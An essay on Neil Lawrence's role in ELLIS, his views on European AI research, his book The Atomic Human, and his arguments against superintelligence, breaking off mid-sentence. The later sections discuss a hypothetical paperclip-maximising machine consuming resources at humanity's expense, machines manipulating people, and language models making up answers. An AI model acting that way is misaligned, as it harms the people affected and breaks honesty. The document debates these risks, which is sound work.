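# Neil Lawrence: ELLIS, The Atomic Human and his views on AI

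## Lawrence's part in ELLIS and his case for European and UK research

Neil Lawrence is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. He is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge and a board member of ELLIS (the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems), a network of European machine learning researchers and research sites. He wrote *The Atomic Human* (2024), a book about human and machine intelligence, and is a public critic of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed AI that could do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

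Lawrence was a professor at Sheffield, where he still has a visiting post, and then spent three years as Director of Machine Learning at Amazon. He left to become the first holder of the Cambridge chair, which was funded by DeepMind, Google's AI company. He also leads ai@cam, the university's main AI programme. The programme traces his current research interests to projects in Africa, where a machine learning system usually has to work from end to end to be useful.

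He also sat on the UK's AI Council, an independent committee that advised ministers on AI from 2018 to 2023. In a recording from the University of Oxford (2023), his host introduces him as interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government expert body. According to SPRIND's interview *Neil Lawrence, DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge* (2026), he is also co-founder and Chief Scientist of a company, Trent AI. The interview contains his fullest recent statement on Europe.

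### What the 2018 letter asked for

ELLIS began with an open letter that a group of machine learning researchers published on 24 April 2018. They argued that machine learning was at the heart of a technological revolution, that Europe's competitiveness would depend on it, and that Europe was "not keeping up". Many of the top laboratories and PhD places were in North America, and both North America and China were investing far more. Basic research was also moving from universities to companies, which paid better and still gave scientists a good deal of freedom. Owners in the US or China controlled most of the companies doing the best work, so a European who left a university for industry could end up working for a foreign firm without leaving the country. These departures left universities with fewer good people to teach the next generation.

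The signatories wrote that AI research had "no shortage of funding" but that it was extremely hard to attract outstanding researchers. So they proposed an institution good enough to keep them. Their model was the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental body that its member states fund jointly. The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) compared the plan with Cern, the particle physics laboratory that European countries created after the war to bring their scientists back from the US.

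ELLIS would have laboratories at the best academic sites in each partner country, its own permanent posts up to full professor, and a European PhD programme. Researchers could split their time between ELLIS and industry, or start companies in which ELLIS would take a modest share. The organisers later added a rule that researchers from other countries would choose each country's fellows, to keep national politics out of appointments.

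Each laboratory would need around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million during the first ten years. That is about the scale of a major Max Planck institute (the Max Planck institutes are Germany's best-known centres for basic research). The signatories wanted to start in 2018.

### The network that exists now

ELLIS began as a members' association, which its founders announced on 6 December 2018 in Montreal at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference. The intergovernmental laboratory needed the support of governments, and by the following spring the researchers had worked out an interim plan. ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) proposed small units inside existing institutions, each with at least €1.5 million a year, while countries prepared for full institutes at up to €30 million a year. In September 2020 the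 units asked governments to include at least €300,000 a year of unrestricted money in each unit's budget, according to ELLIS's *Call to Action*.

The cheaper plan spread quickly. The network grew from a first group of 17 units to 42 units and two institutes in 2025, with 1,942 members, according to ELLIS's *Annual Report 2025*. Members wrote 1,584 joint papers that year, and in December about 2,200 people came to Copenhagen for EurIPS, a new European conference for work accepted at NeurIPS, and for the ELLIS meeting held alongside it. By November 2026 the network had 52 sites in 21 countries and more than 2,300 members, according to ELLIS's *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence*.

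Most of the large laboratories have not been set up. The two institutes are in Tübingen and Finland, and the Finnish one opened only in November 2025. In its annual report, ELLIS describes itself as a "virtual" research institute, and its president, Serge Belongie, writes that volunteers have always been central to it and it will now raise money for full-time staff where it most needs them. EMBL, which ELLIS wanted to resemble, signed a cooperation agreement with it in January 2025. In November 2026 ELLIS also became a partner in the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission has chosen to set up as another distributed, virtual body.

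European researchers got the connections they asked for but very little of the infrastructure. A PhD student in the ELLIS network benefits from having two supervisors in two countries, but doesn't get the machines that a company laboratory would provide.

### What Lawrence did, and when

Lawrence is an ELLIS board member, but the published accounts do not show that he helped to found the organisation. In its founding announcement (2018), ELLIS named seven researchers, including Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge, "and many more". Lawrence is not among the seven. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Top European Machine Learning Scientists Join Forces to Establish European Excellence Network* (2018) identifies eight people in a photograph from the launch, and he is not among them either.

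Those lists are incomplete, though. University of Edinburgh's *European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) launched* (2018) names two Edinburgh professors, Amos Storkey and Chris Williams, among the founders, but the ELLIS announcement mentions neither. Lawrence may have been one of the "many more".

It is also unclear whether Lawrence signed the open letter, which ELLIS now publishes without the names. Nature's *Europe's AI researchers launch professional body over fears of falling behind* (2018) reported almost 200 authors, while TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab* reported 20, some of them from Cambridge.

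His board membership is much better documented. ELLIS members elected him in a July vote as one of five new board members. ELLIS thanked the four departing members, including Max Welling, for helping to build the organisation "from scratch". The announcement gives no year, but Belongie joined the board in the same election, and ELLIS's *American AI expert sets his sights on Europe* (2025) dates Belongie's service from 2022. Lawrence therefore joined the board more than three years after ELLIS was founded. In 2025 the members elected a new board, Belongie succeeded Schölkopf as president, and Lawrence was one of five people who stayed on.

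The board is the main decision-making body of ELLIS. It sets the strategic agenda and works with the directors of the research programmes to carry it out (ELLIS, 2025). These announcements describe the board as a group and do not attribute any particular decision to Lawrence.

His clearest contribution came before he joined the board, through ELISE (European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence), a network of research centres that grew out of ELLIS. It ran on about €12 million of EU money from September 2020. Aalto University in Finland coordinated it, and Cambridge was one of the organising partners until it ended in August 2024, according to ELLIS's *ELISE*. Lawrence was one of five named people who helped to produce its research plan, *Creating a European AI Powerhouse* (2021), which covered security and privacy, explainable systems, certification, the integration of AI into larger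 systems, and ethics.

Lawrence also introduced the plan to the public. In *European Network of AI Excellence Centres publishes strategic research agenda*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), he said ELISE research would make machine learning more sophisticated, make it work well in deployment, and "align technology development with society's needs and concerns". In *Meet the Board* (2026), an ELLIS profile of him, he similarly argued that people should measure progress in AI by its benefit to society.

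### Lungs and critical mass

Well before ELLIS existed, Lawrence had views on how a country should organise this kind of research. In 2014 the UK government put £42 million into a new national data science centre, the Alan Turing Institute, and asked each university that wanted to join for £5 million over five years. Officials wanted a single site and talked of "critical mass". Lawrence, then at Sheffield, went to an open meeting about the plan and was unconvinced. He explained why in a blog post, *Alan Turing Institute critical mass or incubated lungs* (2014).

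Lawrence argued that data science, unlike particle physics, did not need to bring all its scientists together in one place, because it was not building anything like the Large Hadron Collider. British machine learning was already strong thanks to separate groups at Cambridge, Edinburgh, University College London and, more recently, Oxford, which had grown up over about twenty years. He thought this spread made the field robust.

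Lawrence also pointed out that experts were scarce and widely needed. Colleagues at Sheffield constantly asked him for advice, mostly on what current methods could and could not do. This advice rarely involved a new idea, and its value was hard to measure because it often led to no formal collaboration, but a little of it could prevent an expensive mistake. He even wondered whether his group was more useful for its advice than for its research. If much of experts' value lies in such advice, a country should want as many points of contact as possible between them and everyone else. Lawrence compared this to a lung, which needs a large surface area for its volume. He worried that a flagship institute would take too many resources from the network that already worked.

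In May 2015, after the government had chosen the four universities he had named, plus Warwick, he added an update saying he would have picked the same five.

The institute later spread much further, to some 65 university partners. A review in 2023 found problems with its governance and its programmes, including that it was "spread thinly across a broad area", as a speaker told the House of Lords in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025). The institute's new strategy is to put more money into fewer subjects. This is a mild warning for anyone who likes networks. It doesn't refute Lawrence, since the review's complaint was about the number of topics and he was writing about where experts should sit. (He has his own tie to the institute, which funded his research at Cambridge through a Senior AI Fellowship.)

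The collider comparison holds up less well today, because training a leading AI model now does need an enormous machine that only a few organisations can afford. As early as 2019, the researchers behind ELLIS wrote that a shortage of computing was limiting the impact of European groups and contributing to Europe's falling share of top papers. They wanted about €100 million across Europe that year to start fixing it.

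Lawrence was a member of the AI Council when it held discussions in 2022–23 meant to support rapid government action on "national capability" in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. This account comes from ML@CL, his research group at Cambridge.

The lung argument still holds for using AI, as opposed to building it. Only 13.5% of EU firms had adopted AI when the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *The RAISE trilemma*. A bigger computer in one city would do little for the other 86.5%, but advice like the kind Lawrence gave at Sheffield might help them.

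### The case he makes in 2026

Lawrence makes his most direct argument for Europe in the SPRIND interview of May 2026. He is one of ten jurors for the Next Frontier AI Challenge, a two-year, €125 million competition run by SPRIND, the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, to create new AI laboratories in Europe. SPRIND (2026) announced ten teams in July, two of them British. Each team receives up to €3 million in the first stage. The jury then selects up to six teams for a second stage, with €8 million more each, and up to three for a final stage, with another €15.5 million each. SPRIND takes no shares in return for the funding.

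The jurors choose the teams and decide which ones advance at each stage. According to SPRIND's *Meet the jury*, they ask whether a team could "build a lab that shifts the global frontier" if it received serious capital afterwards. They eliminate teams that would probably build something useful but only regionally important.

Lawrence begins the interview by claiming that AI is a radical change in society's "information infrastructure", by which he seems to mean the ways organisations store, move and act on information. He argues that every business and public body grew up around the old infrastructure and is therefore out of date. Nobody knows what the new infrastructure will look like, so it can still be invented, and he expects Europeans to invent it. He credits Europe with a "massive human capital advantage" over the US and China, and says the competition can provide money and contacts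 to go with it. But he thinks Europeans lack confidence because people who focus on "simplistic ideas" like an AI race have convinced them that Europe is irrelevant. He wants applicants to offer something different from today's systems.

He gives no figures for the human capital claim, and the evidence is mixed. The Council of the EU describes Europe as a major hub for basic AI research, but says the EU has 6% of the world's AI players and 3% of AI patents. That fits the 2018 letter's complaint that Europe trains good people but foreign companies get much of the benefit. Lawrence himself went from Sheffield to Amazon and then to a chair funded by Google's AI company. There is also some movement the other way, as the founders of the SPRIND teams include former Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees.

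His dismissal of the race is harder to reconcile with the positions of people and organisations he has worked with. SPRIND justifies the competition in *Next Frontier AI* by saying that Europe is "far behind" the US and China. Allison Duettmann, a fellow juror who runs the Foresight Institute, told SPRIND that there may be a window of two or three years in which a new European laboratory could still matter. The ELLIS letter based its case on competitiveness from the first paragraph, and the stated ambition of the ELISE plan, which Lawrence helped to produce, was European leadership.

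I read him charitably as objecting to one view of the AI race, in which everyone is on the same track and Europe can only follow.

 

Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, similarly says that a team copying what the leading laboratories did five years ago will end up five years behind. SPRIND therefore required every applicant to promise at least a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as energy use or the amount of data a system needs. That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it does not answer Duettmann, because a new idea can also arrive too late.

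Lawrence also differs from the founding text of ELLIS on general intelligence. Some months after the letter came out, its organisers added a passage explaining why they wanted to concentrate on machine learning while a rival initiative, CLAIRE, wanted to cover all of AI. One of their two reasons was that learning-based methods are "our best chance to approach human-level general intelligence". Lawrence questions that aim. He joined the board years later and need not agree with every line from 2018, and a network of more than 2,000 researchers can hold both opinions. But his views on AGI do not represent the position of ELLIS.

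### Confidence and resources

Confidence would matter most if Europe already had the other things it needs, but it is behind on leading AI models. Tech.eu's *SPRIND launches €125M Next Frontier AI challenge to back new AI paradigms* (2026) reported in April that the most capable models have come almost exclusively from the US and China. ELLIS members helped to build EuroLLM-22B, an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages, but with 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) it is small by the standards of the leading laboratories.

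Computing power is also in short supply. A planned EU law is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and it depends on strong support from member states. Even on schedule, the new capacity will arrive well after Duettmann's window closes. Lawrence did not mention computing power in the interview.

Public money remains modest. The European Commission's RAISE programme, which is meant to give scientists shared AI resources, is worth €3 billion. A SPRIND team can win at most €26.5 million over two years, less than the €30 million a year proposed in the 2018 letter for a single mature ELLIS laboratory. SPRIND says it will afterwards help each of the three winners raise €1 billion from public and private investors, but it has not promised them the money.

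Private investment is better evidence for Lawrence's case. In the months before SPRIND announced its teams, AMI Labs in Paris raised more than $1 billion in its first funding round, Ineffable Intelligence in London raised $1.1 billion, and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, raised $650 million. Each sum is several times the budget of the SPRIND competition. These investments show that investors will back European researchers on a large scale, which many had doubted. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the competition and sits on the jury with Lawrence, thinks Europe needs thirty such companies.

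## What The Atomic Human says about human and machine intelligence

Lawrence's impatience with talk of an AI race fits the wider view of intelligence he sets out in *The Atomic Human*. Allen Lane published the book in the UK in June 2024, and PublicAffairs published it in the US that September. The 448-page book covers the history of computing, the Second World War, the moon landings and Lawrence's years at Amazon.

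The title refers to the Greek philosopher Democritus, who thought that anyone who kept cutting up matter would eventually reach a piece too small to cut. ("Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable".) Lawrence applies the idea to people by slicing away each human ability that a machine can replace and asking what remains.

Lawrence's answer is vulnerability rather than an ability. People die, lose those close to them, suffer betrayal and lose their reputations, and he has told interviewers that a computer can't experience any of this. He argues, roughly, that people can express very little of what goes on in their heads, so they have to guess at each other's thoughts and decide whom to trust. They can do this because they share the same limits and have similar things to lose. A machine has nothing to lose, so he thinks people should not hand it decisions that change lives.

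The science writer Brian Clegg, in *The Atomic Human - Neil Lawrence* (2024), thought "god of the gaps" would have been a better image, referring to the idea that science keeps explaining what people once attributed to gods. If the human core is whatever machines can't do yet, it will shrink as they improve. Defining the core as vulnerability avoids this problem, since no new skill would make a computer mortal, but for the same reason it puts no limit on what computers can do. Lawrence also believes that machines without human limits can't fully reproduce human intelligence, and he needs a separate argument about communication to support that claim.

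### The embodiment factor

That argument starts from a ratio he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = rate of computation ÷ rate of communication

Communication is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the result of one coin toss. In *What Kind of AI have we Created?*, Lawrence (2016) took a desktop computer to have 10 gigaflops of computing power (10 billion calculations a second) and a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, which gives 10 calculations per bit. For a person, he took 1 petaflop (10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second) as the computing power needed to simulate a brain, and about 100 bits a second for speech, which gives 10<sup>13</sup>, or ten trillion, calculations per bit.

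A year later, in *Living Together* (2017), Lawrence used an estimate of the brain's computing power that was a thousand times higher, which raised the factor for humans to 10<sup>16</sup>. He compared a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels, and a computer to a go-kart with a small engine and sensible tyres.

The book makes the same point through Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of French *Elle*. A stroke in 1995 left him able to move only his left eyelid, and he dictated his memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking. It took him four hours a day for ten months, at two minutes a word. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that an English word carries about 12 bits on average, so Bauby was communicating at 6 bits a minute, compared with about 2,000 for someone talking normally.

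In this version Lawrence expresses the factor as the time it would take to communicate one second's worth of computation, as he explained in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

| | Computer | Person | Bauby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits communicated per minute | billions | 2,000 | 6 |
| Calculations per second | about 100 billion | a billion billion | a billion billion |
| Time to communicate one second's computation | 20 minutes | 5 billion years | 15 trillion years |

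The last figure is about ten times too large by Lawrence's own numbers. Bauby communicated 333 times more slowly than a normal speaker, and 333 times 5 billion years is about 1.7 trillion years. The error looks like a misplaced decimal point. The wrong figure was in the slides that Lawrence and Mindell (2024) used at the MIT Museum, and Lawrence (2026) was still showing it to an audience in Bedford this July.

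The figure of 5 billion years is also doubtful. At 2,000 bits a minute, a billion billion calculations would take just under a billion years if each counts as one bit, or about 61 billion years if each counts as 64 bits, the conversion Lawrence uses in the 2022 talk.

### What Lawrence infers from it

Lawrence concludes that everyone is "locked in" to some degree, though far less than Bauby was. Since people can't simply transfer their thoughts, each person carries a model of the others, including what the others think of them. A few words or a gesture are then enough to align these models.

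Lawrence's best illustration is a scene the screenwriter Beau Willimon described to him over dinner. A man knows his partner's mother is seriously ill. He comes home, finds his partner sitting silently on the sofa, and goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she realises he knows her mother has died. The sound of the kettle conveys almost no information, and it can mean so much only because they already understand each other so well.

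People apply the same habit to things that have no mind. In the 2022 talk, Lawrence describes a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watching a film of simple moving shapes saw motives and feelings in the shapes. He thinks we make this mistake with computers, fearing a more powerful version of ourselves when the machine works quite differently and has no comparable picture of us. Computers can share data almost as fast as they process it, so they never needed one. He also uses this contrast to argue that superintelligence, meaning a machine that outdoes people in every ability, may be impossible.

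### Testing the numbers

The speech figure is sound. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes a study of 17 languages, all of which convey about 39 bits a second. Lawrence's 2,000 bits a minute is about 33 a second. (His older figure of 100 bits a second was too high. At the 150 words a minute he assumed, each word would have to carry 40 bits.)

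The brain's computation is much harder to measure. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and found it plausible that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second would be enough to match what the brain does. Lawrence's 2016 figure is in the middle of that range, and the book's is ten times higher than the top of it. Using Carlsmith's range, one second of a brain's computation would take between about 10,000 and 100 million years to say aloud. Even the low end is far longer than 20 minutes, so the contrast between people and computers holds even if the estimates of the brain's computation are very wrong.

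A more serious objection concerns what all those calculations are for. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that almost every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, counting only information that affects the result of a task. A fast typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

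Thinking seems to be no faster than acting. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it, taking in about 12 bits a second, and then spend roughly as long solving it. The eyes gather about a billion bits a second. On this account, much of the brain's work is filtering those down to the few that matter. Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that our inner life is far richer than anything we can express. It is named after Elon Musk, who wants brain implants to get around the slowness of typing.

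If they are right, "locked in" is a misleading description of most people. Bauby had sentences ready that he could not get out, but a healthy speaker has no large backlog of unspoken sentences. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with correct answers, and they admit they could not define a rate for dancing or dreaming. Even so, Lawrence can't treat every calculation in the brain as a thought that someone failed to communicate.

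His main conclusion does not depend on the brain estimate. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who absorbed information as fast as a memory champion, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Passing it on at the same pace would take another century, while a computer with Lawrence's gigabit connection could send it in about half a minute. People therefore have to guess most of what others experience, however fast their brains calculate.

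The idea that limits shape how people communicate also has some independent support. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that kept the information shared between earlier and later parts of a message low. The codes broke messages into parts resembling words and phrases, and real languages also kept this shared information low. These findings concern the structure of language. They offer little support for claims about empathy, and even less for Lawrence's 2017 suggestion that consciousness itself might arise from our inability to share our mental states directly.

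### System Zero and the people in charge of it

The social half of the book is about how machines, which communicate quickly, interact with people, who communicate slowly. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and mostly unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Lawrence adds System Zero, the data-driven software that operates underneath both.

A company records what people click on, tests variations on millions of people, and keeps whatever gets the most response. Nobody has to intend any harm. The software learns what people choose when they aren't thinking hard, gives them more of it, and so changes what they see and whom they talk to. In the 2017 paper, Lawrence described it as "fully aligned with what we want, but not what we aspire to". People don't notice its influence, because they have no mental model of it like the one they would have of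 a person trying to persuade them.

Lawrence calls the companies that run these systems the digital oligarchy. They control most personal data and take most of the profit. One remedy he has proposed is the data trust, which would let people pool their rights over their data. He also argues that the companies don't understand their own systems, and his main example is Facebook. After the 2016 US election, Mark Zuckerberg said it was a "crazy idea" that Facebook had helped Donald Trump win. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project that reviewed the book, the company then investigated for 11 months and found that a Russian organisation had used the site to reach 126 million Americans.

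The number counts the people reached and doesn't show how many changed their votes. Clegg has a similar complaint about the book's treatment of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook "likes" to predict personality. He points out that David Sumpter's book *Outnumbered* found such predictions useless for almost every trait. But System Zero does not depend on predicting personality, since a company can learn which headline gets more clicks without knowing why. Lawrence's narrower point about Facebook also stands, because the man in charge did not know what his own system was doing.

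Lawrence explained how this happens in a 2024 post, *The Open Society and its AI*. Large software systems are too complex for one person to understand, so companies divide them among teams, and nobody ends up understanding the whole. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls this "intellectual debt". Lawrence compares it to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who casts a spell he can't control.

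His British example is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. It showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers. Lawrence writes that neither organisation could control the system. The managers could not inspect the software, and their accusers relied on what it reported.

In Goethe's poem, the master returns and restores order. Lawrence gives that role to the institutions of what Karl Popper called the open society, in which professionals such as lawyers, accountants and civil servants solve problems bit by bit. He thinks software companies have weakened these institutions by taking over the records and communications they depended on, and he names OpenAI as the latest apprentice. He recommends open development, arguing that Fujitsu could never have defended Horizon's reliability if outsiders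 had been able to read its code. He also wants to redesign systems so that officials can question them, and suggests that language models could write much of the software this would require.

Horizon is an awkward case for this remedy because lawyers and judges handled the prosecutions, so the professions that were supposed to catch the error helped to perpetuate it. Open code would have helped defendants only if they could find and pay an expert to examine it. Language models have since become much better at writing code, which makes his plan more practical. But they also make it easy to produce software that no person has read, which adds to the intellectual debt.

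### How reviewers received the book

Clegg gave the book four stars out of five and said he had never seen the point about bandwidth put better. But he found the structure "hugely irritating" and compared it to a James Joyce novel. He also wanted more on how to get from today's AI to the kind Lawrence would like. Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher, was much happier with how the book weaves its stories together. In *The Atomic Human by Neil Lawrence*, he says uncertainty connects them, and praises Lawrence for raising questions without forcing his answers on the reader. He warns, though, that readers whose attention drifts for a moment will have to go back several paragraphs.

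Matthew Syed of the *Sunday Times* was gripped by the idea that everyone is locked in. Adam Rutherford, who reviewed the book for the *Guardian*, was less enthusiastic. By Lawrence's account, Rutherford objected to his opening with the Terminator and thought he should have included more diverse voices. Lawrence accepted that he could have done more to include them. Norman Lewis criticised the thesis itself in *Spiked*, arguing that people should resist being portrayed as fragile and limited, and should make the case that humans shape technology.

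Lawrence replied to Clegg that he had mixed the stories deliberately. He said most popular science explains something experts already understand, but nobody knows how AI will turn out, and he wanted readers to feel able to join in.

### Language models and the agents of 2026

Lawrence developed most of these ideas before ChatGPT, and he has had to revise them because of language models. In 2017 he described learning algorithms as ignorant of context and likely to fail in unfamiliar situations. As late as April 2023, in the talk *AI needs to serve people, science, and society*, he maintained that a computer could not understand the depth of the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". He also compared ChatGPT to a new Oxbridge graduate, fluent, plausible and often wrong.

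The book calls this kind of system a human-analogue machine. In a set of slides also titled *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence (2025) introduces the idea with the MONIAC, a machine that modelled a national economy with flowing water. A language model is an analogue of people in a similar sense, because it has learned from their writing to represent the world in ways they recognise. In slides from November 2024, he noted that researchers were already using language models to plan what robots do, since a machine with broad cultural knowledge is better at interpreting ambiguous instructions.

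Human-analogue machines also complicate what Lawrence calls the AI fallacy, the belief that AI will adapt to people when all earlier automation made people adapt to it. In the book he concedes that these machines give a first glimpse of AI that does adapt to people. He then asks how we could stop a machine that understands us from manipulating us.

Language models also weaken the numerical contrast between people and machines. A model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each word fragment it produces. For EuroLLM-22B, which has 22 billion parameters, that comes to about 5 billion calculations per bit of text, using Shannon's 12 bits a word. Lawrence's desktop computer did 10 per bit, so a language model communicating in writing is closer to a person than to that desktop. It also learned about people through the same narrow channel that people use with each other. Lawrence's theory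 is that a narrow channel forces people to model one another, so he had a reason to expect that language models would get good at it. Today's models easily explain the baby shoes story, although that does not show they feel anything about it.

The remaining difference between language models and people is that the models can be copied. A complete copy of EuroLLM-22B takes about six minutes to send at a gigabit a second, and no one can send a lifetime's experience that way.

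Lawrence's practical advice is harder to apply to the agents of 2026, which can write, run and correct software for hours with little supervision. *The AI Moment*, a set of slides for executives, separates intelligent systems, which make decisions on a large scale, from intelligent entities, or "robot-people". It tells managers to ask which decision they are changing, what information it needs, how it can fail and who is accountable. An agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. It makes many small decisions toward a goal, and the manager who set the goal can't list them all in advance. Lawrence's rule that AI should supply "tools not replacements" was easier to follow when models could not finish the job alone. Companies that follow it now must choose to pay people for work that an agent could do.

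His question about accountability has become more urgent for the same reason. Somebody other than the agent has to answer for what it does, because an agent has no career, savings or liberty to lose.

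## Why Lawrence rejects superintelligence and existential-risk framings

Lawrence argued against superintelligence in May 2016, eight years before *The Atomic Human* came out, in a review of *Superintelligence*. This 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had influenced politicians, business leaders and researchers. Bostrom warned that machines might keep improving themselves until they far surpassed people, a runaway process many writers call the singularity. Such a machine might then pursue its goal at humanity's expense. This would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

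Lawrence complained that Bostrom never defined intelligence. Lawrence defined it as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. In most of his objections, he treats intelligence this way, as something that requires resources and has limits.

### Being better at everything

Lawrence took superintelligence to mean outperforming people in every facet of intelligence. He argued that the facets depend on one another, so a gain in one may mean a loss in another. His example was emotional intelligence, which he thinks people developed because they can communicate so little of what they think. A machine might need the same limit on communication to match people's emotional intelligence, and would then lose its ability to share data at enormous speed.

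Bostrom's definition is a little weaker than that. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A machine could meet that standard and still be hopeless at comforting a friend. A machine that fell well short of it, and had no emotional intelligence, could still do great harm if it were far better than people at hacking and planning. Lawrence's trade-off may be real, but it doesn't offer much protection against that harm.

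### Limits to prediction

Lawrence also argued that intelligence must eventually saturate. Good decisions depend on predictions, but nobody can model the world exactly, so every forecaster has to simplify. The resulting errors grow as the forecast extends further ahead, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation. For example, if each extra day of a weather forecast took ten times as much computing, a machine a thousand times faster could forecast only three days further ahead.

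He compared this to machine tools. Engineers used lathes to make better lathes, and the results soon surpassed anything a person could make by hand, but physical limits still prevent infinite precision.

Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, responded to this argument and named Lawrence among those making it. He agreed that the limits are real, but argued that they don't imply that humans are close to them, or that a machine would take long to go from below human level to above it.

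Lawrence had already conceded much of this. He wrote "I tend to agree" about Bostrom's view that saturation is a long way off, and disputed only that the results would be unimaginable. He pointed out that machines were already far better than people at forecasting the weather, and he didn't find that unimaginable. The lathe example also supports Sotala's argument, because lathes reached their limits only after far surpassing human hands.

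Sotala's paper gives some support to Lawrence. It lists professions by how well their experts perform, with chess masters and weather forecasters among the good ones and stockbrokers and parole officers among the bad. Extra intelligence might not help much in fields that give people too little feedback to learn from, but it could help a great deal in programming or mathematics, where a machine can check its answers quickly.

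### Paperclips and suspended judgement

Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make a million paperclips. Even after making them, it can't be completely certain that it succeeded. A "sensible Bayesian agent", one that reasons with probabilities, would never put the chance of failure at exactly zero, so it would keep using up resources to make more paperclips.

Lawrence replied that Bostrom had misused a rule about prior probabilities, the beliefs someone holds before seeing the evidence. He thought the intelligent response to doubt was to hold off acting. The Greek sceptic Aenesidemus recommended suspending judgement, and Lawrence noted that the mathematics of control under uncertainty leads to the same idea. By his definition, an agent that consumed the planet over a tiny doubt would be the opposite of intelligent, because it would be wasting energy.

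But waiting is not always the best choice mathematically. As Lawrence acknowledged in a footnote, the right moment to act depends on how much would be lost by acting and how much by making a mistake. A machine that values only paperclips loses nothing it values by making another one, and slightly reduces the chance of failure. It should therefore carry on, which was Bostrom's point.

Lawrence also objected that a machine with one simple goal would not be superintelligent. Even the simplest human balances many conflicting goals, so the machine would be worse than us in an important respect. Bostrom answers with his orthogonality thesis, which Müller quotes. It holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips.

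Lawrence's own definition of intelligence ended up close to this. Rob Bensinger and Michael Tetelman pointed out that the definition was sloppy. Lawrence agreed and added that he meant intelligence "for a given task". By that standard, a machine that is brilliant at making paperclips is intelligent, even if the task is foolish.

His argument about how engineers build these systems was stronger. The objectives they give machine learning programs suit narrow jobs such as classification and aren't final goals. Today's chatbots go through several kinds of training, and nobody writes a single purpose into them. The paperclip machine therefore describes current AI poorly, although a system with muddled goals could also do harm.

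Current language models also cast doubt on the idea that intelligence brings caution. They can solve hard problems, yet they sometimes make up an answer when they lack the information to give a correct one. Restraint seems to depend at least partly on how a company trains its model.

Summarising a March 2026 talk in *Neil Lawrence's Talks*, Lawrence (2026) wrote that robust systems need explicit "I don't know" behaviour. He proposed giving every subtask a time limit, by which an agent must finish with evidence, report that it has no answer or bring in a person. This advice is consistent with his 2016 view that such restraint is part of intelligence.

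### The artificial general vehicle

Lawrence's best-known argument against AGI is an analogy from *The Atomic Human*. He argues that no single vehicle is right for every journey, from a trip to the shop at the end of the road to a flight to New York. He told Phelan, in *AI is not our enemy* (2025), that "exactly the same is true for intelligence". He called AGI an absurd notion that misleads businesses about what to do.

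This is sensible business advice, since a small program that does one job well is often cheaper and more reliable than a huge model, just as a bicycle is better than an airliner for buying milk. It is much weaker as an argument that AGI is impossible, because software doesn't have the physical limits of a vehicle. A vehicle has one body, so the wings that get it across the Atlantic get in the way on a side street. The same language model can write a letter, debug a program and call on a specialised tool when it needs one. Someone with enough different vehicles can make every journey, and a system that always picked or built the right tool would likewise be general in the sense that AGI's supporters care about.

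### Superintelligence as perpetual motion

In November 2025, as Meta was investing billions in superintelligence, Lawrence published a blog post titled *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*. In it, he imagined the car industry of 1925 promising investors a car that needs no fuel, and wrote that he had "no doubt" the promise of superintelligence was just as silly.

The second law of thermodynamics rules out a car that runs without fuel. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never falls in an isolated system, so no engine can do work forever without a supply of energy. Lawrence wants an equivalent law for intelligence, and he starts from the puzzle of Maxwell's demon, a tiny imaginary being that guards a door between two boxes of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one box heats up and the other cools down, which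 seems to violate the second law.

One solution is that the demon has to remember what it sees and eventually clear its memory. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

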